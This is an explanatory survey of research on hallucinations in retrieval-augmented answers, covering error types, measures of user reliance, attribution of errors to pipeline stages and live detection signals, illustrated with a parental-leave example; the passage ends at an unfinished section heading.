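# How users are helped to judge whether a retrieval-augmented answer is hallucinated

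## What is a hallucination in a retrieval-augmented answer, and what must the user judge?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. Companies use it so that staff can ask questions about manuals and contracts in plain language. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, use it on web pages. Without retrieval, a language model has only its model memory, meaning what it learned in training. That training ends at some date and does not include a firm's private files. Retrieval supplies the missing text without retraining the model.

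Language models produce fluent statements, usually called hallucinations, that are false or have no basis in any source. Retrieval makes hallucinations rarer but does not eliminate them, so the person reading a retrieval-augmented answer still has to decide whether to use it. That decision is hard because an answer can match the retrieved document and still be wrong.

### From document to answer

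In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline modeled on those that companies run, and its steps are typical. Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts each document in the corpus (the collection it can search) into passages called chunks. The simplest method takes a fixed number of words at a time, with a little overlap, and often separates a sentence from the one that explains it. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and the system stores these lists in an index.

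When an employee types a question, the retriever converts it into numbers in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. Some retrievers match words instead, which takes little compute and works well unless the question and the passage use different words for the same thing. A reranker, usually a second language model, then reads the question alongside each of these passages and reorders them. The generator, the language model that writes the answer, receives the question and only the top few passages. Errors can enter at any of these stages, and the finished answer doesn't show where they did.

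Many newer systems don't follow a fixed sequence of steps. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, distinguish pipelines, where the designer sets the order of steps in advance, from agents, where the model chooses during the run whether to search, what to search for and how often. Models differ widely in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models with web search available. GPT-5.3-chat used it for 140 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Users therefore can't assume that a chatbot retrieved anything before answering.

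### Four answers about parental leave

An employee might ask a system that searches the staff handbook how many weeks of paid parental leave she gets. The answer can fail in four ways.

| Case | Retrieved passage | Answer | Does it follow from the passage? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 16 weeks | 26 weeks | No, the passage contradicts it | No |
| Added claim | 16 weeks | 16 weeks, which parents may split into two blocks | The 16 weeks do, the two blocks don't | The 16 weeks are; the two blocks may be |
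| Outdated handbook | 16 weeks, in last year's edition; the company now gives 20 | 16 weeks | Yes | No |
| Missing section | Rules on sick leave, nothing on parental leave | 12 weeks | No | Only by luck |

The wrong number is what most people mean by "hallucination". It is a contradicting claim, or intrinsic hallucination. The remark about two blocks is an unsupported claim, or extrinsic hallucination, because the passage neither states nor contradicts it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) points out that extrinsic additions are often accurate, since the model can draw on knowledge from outside the source. The company may well allow two blocks, but the employee can't learn that from the passage.

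An answer can be true but unsupported by the retrieved text. In an example from Tay (2025), *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?*, the retrieved text covers the Eiffel Tower's height and year of completion, but the user asks where the tower is and the model correctly answers Paris. How much a reader may infer from a source before a claim counts as unsupported is partly subjective. RAGTruth, a test collection of RAG answers with hallucinations marked by hand, has a special label for statements that are missing from the source but probably true, such as that a restaurant takes credit cards. Keeping too strictly to the source can also make a tool miss obvious inferences. Tay gave Google's NotebookLM a source that gave January 1, 1959 as the start of Lee Kuan Yew's term as prime minister of Singapore, and asked whether Lee was born after January 2 of that year. In early 2025, NotebookLM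 failed to give the obvious answer, no, while GPT-4o answered correctly.

Support also has to be judged claim by claim, because an answer usually contains several claims. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) gives the example "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source mentions the possible 15-year prison term but gives no arrest date, and nothing in the wording shows which part is supported. The answer about 16 weeks in two blocks is also only partly supported, and an employee who rejected all of it as "hallucinated" would lose the number she needed.

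In the outdated handbook example, the retriever found the right passage and the model copied the figure correctly, but the figure is wrong because the company raised the entitlement and nobody replaced the old edition. The answer and the passage both give 16, so the answer would pass a check by a detector (a program that judges whether a claim or an answer has support) or by a careful employee who opens the citation and reads it. Only something outside the passage could expose the error, such as a date on the edition, a newer document in the corpus, or a colleague in personnel.

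Researchers have reasons for setting aside answers that repeat an error in their source. Leung and colleagues exclude faults in the corpus from their classification because they want to trace errors that arise inside the system. Tay argues that academic users prefer an answer that is faithful to its source even when the source is wrong, because they can look up the source and judge it. That preference is sensible for scholars, whose job includes judging sources, but it poorly suits someone who just wants to know when she has to be back at work.

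If the handbook has no section on parental leave, the system should say so, but models often supply an answer anyway. In one case collected by Leung and colleagues, the question was how much a company raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved passages covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the system answered that the company had raised nothing. A model can be good at reading documents and still make things up. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3, with a context of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), scored 88.3% for grounding its answers in the documents but fabricated answers to 30.4% of questions about things that did not exist.

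An employee who opens the citation will at least notice that the passage is about sick leave, not parental leave. But she can't tell whether the handbook doesn't cover parental leave or the retriever missed the page that does.

### How common unsupported claims are

Unsupported statements are common enough that regular users of current products will encounter them. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and compared the statements in the AI Overviews, which Google's Gemini model writes, with the pages they cited. After correcting for their automatic classifier's errors, they estimated that a cited page supported 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%) of the cited statements they could score. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. The questions came from a medical benchmark and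 were longer than ordinary searches, so unsupported statements are probably less common in everyday use. The paper mentions an earlier audit of simpler, non-medical queries in which 11% of claims lacked support.

Amani and colleagues applied a more lenient test, counting a claim as supported if it had a basis in any page the search returned, whether or not the answer cited that page. In answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, 15% to 20% or more of the claims were unsupported. This difference in the test explains part of the gap between the two studies' results. Missed retrieval can't fully explain unsupported claims, because models make them even when the experimenter gives them the source text. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates in that setting for a selection of models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B.

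All of these percentages depend on the checker. In an audit of Reddit Answers, which summarizes Reddit discussions, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) compares two automatic checkers on the same 2,000 claims. One flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%. Of all the claims, 8.7% were flagged by both checkers and 31.1% by at least one. Financial questions had the highest rate of flagged claims under both, so comparisons between topics may be more reliable than any single rate.

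The evidence conflicts on whether claims supported by their sources are more likely to be true. Amani and colleagues had a language model rate claims for factuality on a scale up to 5. Claims in ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.47 when the adjacent citation supported them and 2.84 when they had no basis in any retrieved page. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship (a correlation of 0.01) between how well an overview's statements matched their sources and how the overview scored on accuracy and completeness against criteria written by physicians.

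The conflict is probably smaller than it appears. Of the accuracy points the overviews lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for stated errors. Comparing an answer with its sources won't reveal a warning that the answer should have included but didn't. The health result is therefore weak evidence on whether an individual supported claim is more likely to be true, but it does mean that a patient can't assume a well-sourced overview is medically sound.

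### What the user does with the answer

Users sometimes accept a wrong answer, which is overreliance, and sometimes reject a right one, which is underreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance as a behavior and distinguish it from trust, which is a state of mind. An employee in a hurry, for example, may act on an answer she distrusts. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the actual chance that the answer is right. Reliance is appropriate when the user can tell right answers from wrong ones and acts accordingly. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, adopt roughly this definition from earlier work.

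Underreliance gets less attention than overreliance, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that it can be just as harmful. A parent who disbelieves a correct answer that they are entitled to 16 weeks of leave, and goes back to work after ten, loses six weeks.

An example shows why both have to be counted. Suppose a company tries three interfaces for its handbook system, and with each one a user sees 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

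| | Interface A | Interface B | Interface C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 (90%) | 76 (95%) | 68 (85%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 16 (80%) | 19 (95%) | 6 (30%) |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 76 | 77 | 82 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 82% | 80% | 92% |

A correct decision is accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, so A's user makes 72 + 4 = 76 of them, B's user 76 + 1 = 77 and C's user 68 + 14 = 82. B's user makes slightly more correct decisions than A's, even though she can't tell right answers from wrong ones. She accepts 95% of both, and would do as well by rejecting one answer in twenty at random. A's user can tell them apart at least to some extent.

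B scores higher than A only because most of the answers are right, so accepting an answer is usually the correct decision. A user who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would make 80 correct decisions, more than A or B and only two fewer than C. If only half the answers were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, correct decisions would drop to 55 in 100 for A and 50 for B, but only to about 78 for C. The single accuracy figure mixes the user's skill with the system's error rate, which will change as soon as the company updates the model or the handbook.

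C's drawback is that its user turns down 12 right answers, compared with 4 for B's user. If turning down a right answer means a two-minute call to personnel, and accepting a wrong one means a month without pay, C is clearly worth having. With other stakes it might not be. Readers who have both acceptance rates can decide how much each mistake matters, but with only the total they have to weigh the two equally, even when that doesn't make sense.

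Studies therefore need to report results for right and wrong answers separately, and many don't. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported decision accuracy, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance. So at least five reported overreliance but not underreliance by name, although some may have covered it with another measure. A drop in overreliance alone is weak evidence of improvement, because an interface that made people suspicious of every answer would produce the same drop.

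### Other ways of measuring reliance

The agreement fraction is the share of a user's decisions that match the system's. In the invented example it is 88% for A, 95% for B and 74% for C, so B, the user with no discernment, scores highest. The switch fraction is the share of the user's initial disagreements with the system in which she then changed her mind. Neither fraction accounts for whether the system was right.

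Two ratios do. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets them out along with the cruder measures, and both require the user to commit to an answer of her own before seeing the system's:

- Relative AI reliance: of the times the user began wrong and the system was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the times the user began right and the system was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

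If a user's first answer is wrong on 30 questions that the system gets right, and she switches to the system's answer on 24 of them, her relative AI reliance is 0.8. If her first answer is right on 10 questions that the system gets wrong, and she keeps it on 4 of them, her relative self-reliance is 0.4. She usually accepts correct advice, but she also accepts wrong advice more than half the time.

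These ratios are informative, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis had people decide first and see the advice afterwards. But that procedure doesn't suit retrieval well, because an employee who consults the handbook usually has no answer of her own. Acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are less refined, but they describe what she does.

All of these measures are harder to apply to long answers, because the user can accept part of an answer and leave the rest. Our employee, for example, might plan around 16 weeks and ignore the remark about two blocks. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend scoring acceptance by component and recording whether users open the sources. Frequent acceptance with little verification (checking answers against a source) is a warning sign even if every answer in the session happened to be right. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose testing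 whether users' behavior is calibrated by plotting how often they rely on answers against how often those answers are correct. The line rises when calibration is good, but would be flat for B's user, who accepts 95% of answers whatever their quality.

Much of this cannot be observed outside the laboratory. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that chat logs record what users type next, but mostly omit what they privately believed and what they later did.

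### Why asking users about trust is not enough

The easiest measure to use is a questionnaire. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent example, designed to take about four minutes. It has five pairs of statements, each with one favorable and one unfavorable statement, covering factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation and response to correction. The user rates each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The score for a pair is the favorable rating minus the unfavorable one, divided by four. The total is the average of the five pair scores and ranges from −1 to +1.

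Müller and colleagues tested the scale on 193 people, each of whom questioned two of five commercial chatbots, partly with trick prompts about people and events that do not exist. The items had good internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha was 0.87, with a maximum of 1). Participants gave the chatbots 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for sources and 0.09 for presentation, so untraceable claims and confident wording bothered them more than the errors they perceived.

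The score measures hallucination only as users perceived it. Nobody checked the chatbots' answers against the facts, and Müller and colleagues say that the score has not yet been correlated with any objective measure of hallucination. They also accept that users can't report errors they miss, so a system that is confidently and undetectably wrong will score high. For example, the employee with the outdated handbook reads "16 weeks", opens the citation and finds 16 weeks. She then strongly agrees that the response was factually reliable and strongly disagrees that the system made things up. Her ratings give a score of (2 − (−2)) / 4 = 1, the maximum, even though the chatbot's answer is wrong.

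Knowing how often a system is right doesn't help a user decide whether a particular answer is right. A user may correctly believe that the system is right four times in five, and so be well calibrated about the system as a whole, yet still accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. An interface could therefore raise reported trust, or even make it more accurate on average, while users went on accepting 95% of the wrong answers. Self-reported trust is worth recording as a measure of users' attitudes, but it can't show that they have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

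## Which stage fails, and can that be established afterwards?

The employee whose search turned up only the rules on sick leave can't tell whether the handbook lacks the answer or the retriever missed it. An investigator who knows the right answer, can read the whole corpus, and has a log of what each stage received and passed on can in principle trace a wrong answer to the stage that caused it. But people and programs working from the same records often identify different stages.

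### Sixteen types of error

Leung and colleagues sort wrong answers into 16 types. Three arise when the system cuts documents into passages, three in retrieval, two in reranking and eight in generation. The table gives one example per stage from their own pipeline.

| Stage | Question | What went wrong | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | What platform did Sunrise Holidays introduce in April 2019? | The cut fell just after the sentence that names an online booking platform, and the passage begins with "The launch of this user-friendly platform" | Not specified |
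| Retrieval | What large financing did Vanguard Media Group undertake in 2019, and Energex in 2021? | All the top passages concerned only one of the two companies | For Vanguard, an acquisition presented as financing |
| Reranking | Who got the longer sentence, H. Price or G. Torres? | The retriever found Price's eight years, but the reranker placed that passage too low to reach the generator | Torres, with four years |
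| Generation | What sentences did Q. Ruiz and M. Ward get? | The generator mixed up facts about the two defendants | Ward got four years, and Ruiz may appeal within 30 days (Ruiz got five years) |

The scheme leaves out faults in the corpus, so an investigator who applied it to the outdated handbook would find that every stage had worked.

Splitting texts into passages can lose information that no later stage can recover. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, split short texts into 80-token passages and discarded leftover pieces of 20 tokens or fewer. This step alone removed the answers to 23 of 500 questions, compared with three when the passages were 140 tokens long.

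### How RAGEC assigns an error to a stage

Leung and colleagues also built a classifier, RAGEC, which relies on the right answer throughout. GPT-4o first compares the system's answer with the reference answer and picks out the wrong ones. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then marks the passages that someone would need in order to answer correctly. It does this ten times, and RAGEC keeps the passages that it marked more than eight times. The remaining checks run backwards from the end of the pipeline:

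1. Did more than half of the needed passages reach the generator? If so, RAGEC assigns the error to generation. It does the same if no passage contains the answer, on the grounds that the generator should have declined to answer.
2. If not, did the reranker drop a needed passage that the retriever had found? If so, the error belongs to reranking.
3. If not, do the needed passages mention what the question asks about? GPT-4o-mini lists the concepts in the question and looks for each one in those passages. If it finds fewer than 80% of them, RAGEC assigns the error to cutting, and otherwise to retrieval.

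The last check works because a bad cut separates a fact from the words that a search would match. If the cut leaves the heading "Parental leave" at the end of one passage and "Employees receive 16 weeks" at the start of the next, the second passage has the answer but doesn't mention parental leave. The retriever will probably miss that passage, but the error occurred when the document was cut.

The main test used the English part of DragonBall, a set of questions about generated financial, legal and medical documents. RAGEC classified 832 of the 3,108 answers as wrong. Leung and colleagues then checked 406 of these by hand, confirmed that 377 were wrong, and assigned each to a stage themselves.

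| Stage | All 832 errors, by RAGEC | 377 errors, by hand | The same 377, by RAGEC | 534 errors after changes to the pipeline, by RAGEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | 239 (28.7%) | 77 | 83 | 88 |
| Retrieval | 262 (31.5%) | 161 | 127 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 (7.1%) | 46 | 45 | 28 |
| Generation | 272 (32.7%) | 93 | 122 | 288 |

(Leung and colleagues print 29.7% for cutting, but their counts give 28.7%.)

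RAGEC classed only 34 of the 832 errors as fabricated content, but it classifies errors by cause, so that count can leave out some hallucinations. If the retriever misses a page and the model invents a number, the error counts under retrieval. Another 178 errors count as misinterpretation, and a reader would call many of those hallucinations too, since the answer conflicts with the passage. The low count suggests only that the model seldom made things up when it had the passages it needed. Leung and colleagues take it as a sign that research on RAG pays too much attention to hallucination and too little to chunking and retrieval, which is a broader claim than the figure supports.

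RAGEC assigned 218 of the 377 errors (57.8%) to the same stage as the human annotators did. Labelling every error as retrieval would have matched the annotators on 43%. RAGEC assigned too many errors to generation. Of the 122 it placed there, the annotators agreed on 62 and attributed 40 to retrieval. A developer who replaced the language model because RAGEC had assigned an error to generation would be working on the wrong stage about half the time. The other designs Leung and colleagues tried did worse.

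Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences between the rules, not from mistakes in applying them. The annotators looked for the earliest stage that went wrong, while RAGEC works backwards from the last stage and stops as soon as it finds that the generator had more than half of what it needed. Suppose an answer depends on three passages, the retriever finds two, and the model garbles those. The annotators would classify this as a retrieval failure, while RAGEC would classify it as a generation failure. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) uses a stricter rule than RAGEC, attributing the failure to missing evidence if any needed item is absent, whatever the model did with the rest.

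RAGEC is more useful for a whole batch of errors than for a single answer. Because it pointed to cutting and retrieval, Leung and colleagues moved the cuts to sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the generator. The share of correct answers rose from 73.3% to 82.8%. Errors assigned to the three stages before generation fell from 560 to 246, while those assigned to generation barely changed, as one would expect if the diagnosis was roughly right. This is modest evidence, because nobody compared it with the same amount of tuning done without RAGEC, and a developer might well have tried passing on more passages anyway.

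### Why the shares differ between studies

These percentages describe one pipeline. On CLAPnq, a set of questions about Wikipedia, RAGEC found no cutting errors, because people had already divided the articles into self-contained passages. The generator was Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model would presumably make fewer generation errors.

Definitions matter as much as the pipeline does. The system that Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), in *FAIR-RAG*, describe searches in up to three rounds. After each round, a language model compares the evidence with a checklist of what the question requires and decides whether to go on. They sorted 200 of its errors, using a language model and a human expert:

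- retrieval, 32.5%
- generation, 31.0%
- the evidence check, 24.5%
- the wording and filtering of searches, 12.0%

FAIR-RAG's figures for retrieval and generation failures are similar to RAGEC's, but they measure something different. In FAIR-RAG, retrieval failed mainly because the corpus didn't contain the fact. If the handbook has no section on parental leave and the system answers "12 weeks", the error would be a retrieval failure under FAIR-RAG's scheme and a generation failure under RAGEC's.

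Which stage fails also depends on the type of question. Retrieval accounted for 47% of FAIR-RAG's errors on TriviaQA, which asks for obscure single facts. On questions that need several steps, the evidence check's share of errors rose to between 28% and 32%.

A study of legal questions shows how the recorded cause of an error can mislead. *Where Does Legal AI Fail?* (Kim and Lee, 2025) tested 12 versions of a pipeline on 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had put to the Ministry of Economy and Finance and government experts had answered. The versions combined three search methods, two rerankers and two generators (GPT-4o and EXAONE-3.5, a Korean model). For 52% to 56% of the questions, depending on the search method, none of the laws that the expert cited was among the first 200 search results, and the generator received only 20. Yet misinterpretation of the law was recorded as the cause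 of about 72% of GPT-4o's wrong answers, and incorrect retrieval as the cause of only about 27%.

Most of the apparent contradiction between these numbers comes from how Kim and Lee obtained the labels. They gave GPT-4o the question, the system's answer and the expert's answer, but not the documents the system had retrieved, and had it pick a cause from a list. The label "incorrect retrieval" meant that the answer relied on a wrong, irrelevant or non-existent law. If the search missed the right statute and the model recalled it from training but misapplied it, GPT-4o would label the error a misinterpretation. The 72% therefore describes the wrong answers themselves and doesn't show which stage produced them. The hit rates are better evidence about the search, although a law the expert didn't cite may sometimes have been enough to answer the question.

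Kim and Lee also argue that finding more of the relevant laws can make answers worse, because extra material overloads the generator. Their regressions give this little support. Better coverage in the first 200 results was associated with fewer correct answers in eight of the 12 versions, but the association was statistically significant in only two. The generator also received 20 documents every time, so better coverage could not have given it more documents to process. Good ranking of the top 20 was associated with more correct answers in 11 of the 12 versions, significantly in three. All of these are associations across questions that may differ in difficulty.

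Muthyam tested the overload idea more directly by changing the number of passages. Going from three to five 120-token passages raised the share of prompts that contained the answer from 76.6% to 81.8%, but the share of outputs that exactly matched the right answer fell from 49.6% to 19.6%. The generator was a small, old model with an input limit of 512 tokens, so some prompts may have been too long for it.

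A faulty stage doesn't always produce a wrong answer, which makes it even harder to tell which stage failed. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, labeled every stage in 1,500 runs of five open-source pipelines. In 37% of the runs at least one stage was faulty, and more than a third of those runs still ended in a correct answer. In one of their examples, an employee asks what GDPR stands for. The retriever misses the definition, but the model answers correctly from memory. The model can't make up for the same fault when she asks about the company's own procedures, which it can't know without retrieval.

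Of the 357 runs that ended in a wrong answer, 71% had a fault somewhere before the generator. But since so many faults do no harm, finding one upstream of a wrong answer doesn't prove that it was the cause. Another of their illustrations concerns parental leave. The chatbot tells an employee that the documents don't cover it, and the developer suspects the retriever. The log shows that the generator received the passage with the number of days and ignored it. (Their own tool looks for faults without knowing the right answer, a task that belongs to the next section.)

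### When the system searches in several rounds

The problem gets worse with agents, because each search depends on what the previous one found. In one test question, the agent has to name the president of the new country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the country where Satyo Husodo was born. An agent that answers correctly learns in the first round that Husodo was born in Indonesia, in the second that the other country is East Timor, and in the third that its president is Francisco Guterres. If the first round goes wrong, the agent may search for the wrong things afterwards, making the later rounds look bad too, or it may happen to find better evidence and recover.

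An ordinary log doesn't show which search round caused a wrong answer, so nobody can use it to check a diagnosis. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, therefore introduce the fault themselves. Their benchmark, AgenticRAG-FP, starts from a run that ended in a correct answer and corrupts the evidence in one chosen round, for example by emptying the search results, replacing them with irrelevant documents or adding a false claim. The agent then continues from that round, with new searches and a new answer. If the new answer is wrong, each diagnostic method has to identify the corrupted round.

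Pothuru and colleagues compared three methods on questions that need three steps, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent:

- The coverage check looks for the words of the right answer in each round's documents and names the earliest round that lacks them.
- The judge is a language model that reads the whole log and names the earliest mistake.
- The repair test redoes one round's search with clean documents, leaves the other rounds as they were and asks for a new answer. It names the earliest round whose repair makes the answer right.

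The table gives the share of failed runs in which each method named the right round.

| Method | Fault in round 1 (43 failed runs) | Round 2 (36) | Round 3 (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage check | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Judge | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Repair test | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Always naming round 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The 0.91 is less impressive beside the bottom row, because the coverage check picked round 1 in 96 of the 100 failed runs, wherever the fault was. A document about Husodo's birthplace won't mention Francisco Guterres even when everything is working, so the first round nearly always fails the check. The method therefore scores well only when the fault is in round 1. Picking one of the three rounds at random would score about 0.33, and the judge did no better than that for faults in the first two rounds.

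All three methods were given the reference answer, which a system doesn't have when it answers a real user. The samples are small because only failed runs count, and the agent recovered from more than 80% of the planted faults. The failed runs at each depth also come from different questions, so the rows don't show how accuracy changes for the same question when the fault occurs later.

Pothuru and colleagues also planted subtler faults by changing a single fact in an otherwise relevant document, and pooled the results from two agents and two sets of questions. For faults in round 2, the judge scored 0.49 and the repair test 0.59, but with 51 failed runs that difference could easily be chance. A second repair test, which fixes one round and then lets the agent redo everything after it, scored 0.92 for faults in round 1 but only 0.14 for faults in round 2.

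That drop probably occurs because the test tries the rounds in order, starting with the first. When the agent restarts from round 1, it also repeats round 2 with clean documents, so the planted fault disappears and the test attributes the repair to round 1. In the run about East Timor, the program had replaced the country's name in round 2 with "Chris Harrison", and the agent ended by saying that the president's name was not provided. The coverage check and the test that redoes later rounds both identified round 1 as the source of the fault, and the judge identified round 3. Only the test that leaves the other rounds unchanged identified round 2.

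That test has the opposite weakness. If a fault in round 1 led the agent to search for the wrong thing in round 2, fixing round 1 alone may not help, because the evidence from round 2 is still about the wrong thing.

### What counts as the stage at fault

Better methods would not settle every case, because people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about the fault. Suppose a research associate asks how many weeks of parental leave she gets. The system first searches for her type of contract, and the retriever returns a passage about research assistants, who are temporary staff. It then searches for the leave of temporary staff and finds a passage that gives them 10 weeks and adds that research associates don't count as temporary. The model overlooks this remark and answers 10 weeks. The right answer is 16. There are at least three reasonable ways to assign the blame:

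- The first fault was the retriever's, when it returned the passage about research assistants. Everything after that followed from it.
- The last chance to recover was the generator's. It had a sentence in front of it showing that the 10 weeks didn't apply to her, and it could have searched again.
- The cheapest repair may involve neither. If the system attached each employee's contract type to her question, it wouldn't need the first search at all.

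Most researchers treat the first fault as the point of failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. *Configuring RAG Systems* (2026) recommends comparing a faulty run with a known good one and fixing the fault where they first diverge. For instance, if a filter drops good passages because someone renamed a label during indexing, the developer should fix the label rather than the model's instructions.

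This is sensible advice for a developer who wants to prevent the next error. But the definition is harder to apply than it sounds, because "ultimately causes" is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. In the example, either correcting the first search or reading the second passage more carefully would have led to the right answer. Unlike the developer, the employee can't repair the retriever, but she can reread the cited passage, and in this case that would have been enough to show her the mistake.

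One way to judge a diagnosis is to see whether acting on it fixes the answer. In *Doctor-RAG*, Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find the earliest failure in an agent's run and name its type, then applied a repair suited to that type. For example, if the search missed the evidence, the system rewords the query and retrieves more documents. If the evidence was there but the reasoning was wrong, it keeps the documents and reasons again from the point of failure.

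The repair produced the right answer in 22.1% of failed runs when the diagnosis was correct and in 10.5% when it was wrong. Running the question again without a diagnosis fixed between 7% and 17%, depending on the agent and the model, so a repair based on a wrong diagnosis worked about as well as rerunning the question. The 22.1% is somewhat inflated by answers that were right in substance but wrong in form, which are easier to fix. The repair fixed 17.7% of correctly diagnosed retrieval errors.

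"Correct" here means the diagnosis matched the label from a larger language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, which had also supplied the training examples. The 81.3% accuracy that Jiao and colleagues report therefore measures how well the small model reproduces the large one's labels. Nobody checked those labels against planted faults. The repair rates are better evidence that the diagnoses contain real information, although runs that are easy to diagnose may also be easier to repair.

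## What can the system signal at the moment it answers?

Most of the diagnoses above require knowing the right answer. When an employee asks how many weeks of parental leave she gets, the system has no reference answer to compare with. It can base a warning only on her question, the passages it retrieved and the answer it has just written, plus the numbers inside the language model if the company runs the model itself.

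### Do the passages contain an answer?

The retriever and the reranker score each passage before the model writes anything, so these scores are the signal that needs the least extra computation. A low top score suggests that the search found nothing on the subject. A high score is much weaker evidence, because a passage can be on the right subject without answering the question. For example, the rules on sick leave would probably score well for a question about parental leave, because the two share most of their vocabulary.

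*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test, in which the passages are sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in them. "Plausible" only means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. The test allows a reader to combine facts but not to invent links between them. For example, a passage stating that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't show where Bob was born. The passages would show this if they added that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

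The test doesn't require knowing the answer, so a system can run it live with a language model as the judge. Joren and colleagues labeled 115 difficult cases by hand, many with passages that named the right person or thing without answering the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, matched the labels in 93% of cases. Checking whether the passages contained the reference answer, which a live system wouldn't have, matched them in 81%.

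A test of this kind is needed because retrieved text makes models less likely to decline to answer. In experiments by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%.

But a verdict on the passages doesn't show whether the answer is right. Models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the judge had found the passages insufficient. Some of these answers came from training, and others were guesses, for example on yes-or-no questions. Sometimes the passages supplied just the information that the model lacked. A system that refused to answer whenever the passages were insufficient would therefore withhold many correct answers.

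Joren and colleagues instead combine the judge's sufficiency verdict with the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. A simple statistical model turns the two into one score, and the system declines to answer when the score is too low. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of right answers by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. However, for Gemma on a set of hard multi-step questions, the sufficiency verdict added nothing to the model's own estimate.

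### Does each claim follow from the passages?

A different kind of check starts from the finished answer. A detector splits the answer into claims and compares each one with the retrieved passages. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break up compound sentences, replace pronouns so that each claim can stand alone, and record where in the answer each claim occurs. The detector then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. The support score is the fraction of claims labelled as supported.

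Suppose the employee reads, "You get 16 weeks of paid leave, which you may split into two blocks." If the passage mentions only the 16 weeks, it supports one of the two claims and the score is 0.5. A detector that treats each sentence as a single claim would give 0. A longer answer with nine correct details and the wrong number of weeks would get a reassuring 0.9, even though the one fact she asked for is wrong. The results for individual claims are therefore more useful to her than the overall score.

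Even a score of 1 guarantees neither truth nor completeness, as the outdated handbook shows.

Some detectors do this job much better than others, even when they run on the same language model. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested several on answers to questions about companies' financial reports. Some of the answers came from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and others from GPT-4.1 mini. In the table, precision is the share of flagged answers that contained a hallucination, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flagged. The first three detectors are ready-made products, and all three used GPT-4.1.

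| Detector | Precision, Qwen's answers | Recall, Qwen's answers | Precision, GPT-4.1 mini's answers | Recall, GPT-4.1 mini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 68% | 90% | 75% | 77% |
| TruLens | 90% | 54% | 49% | 96% |
| RefChecker | 85% | 69% | 71% | 12% |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 77% | 93% | 92% | 66% |

RefChecker found over two thirds of the hallucinated answers from one model and an eighth of those from the other. TruLens caught just over half of the first model's and almost all of the second's, but about half its flags on the second model were wrong. A company that tests a detector on one model's answers can't assume that it will behave the same after the model is upgraded. The reference labels are imperfect, since Tan and colleagues took them from another detector and kept those that at least one of two language models confirmed.

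### What commercial checks return

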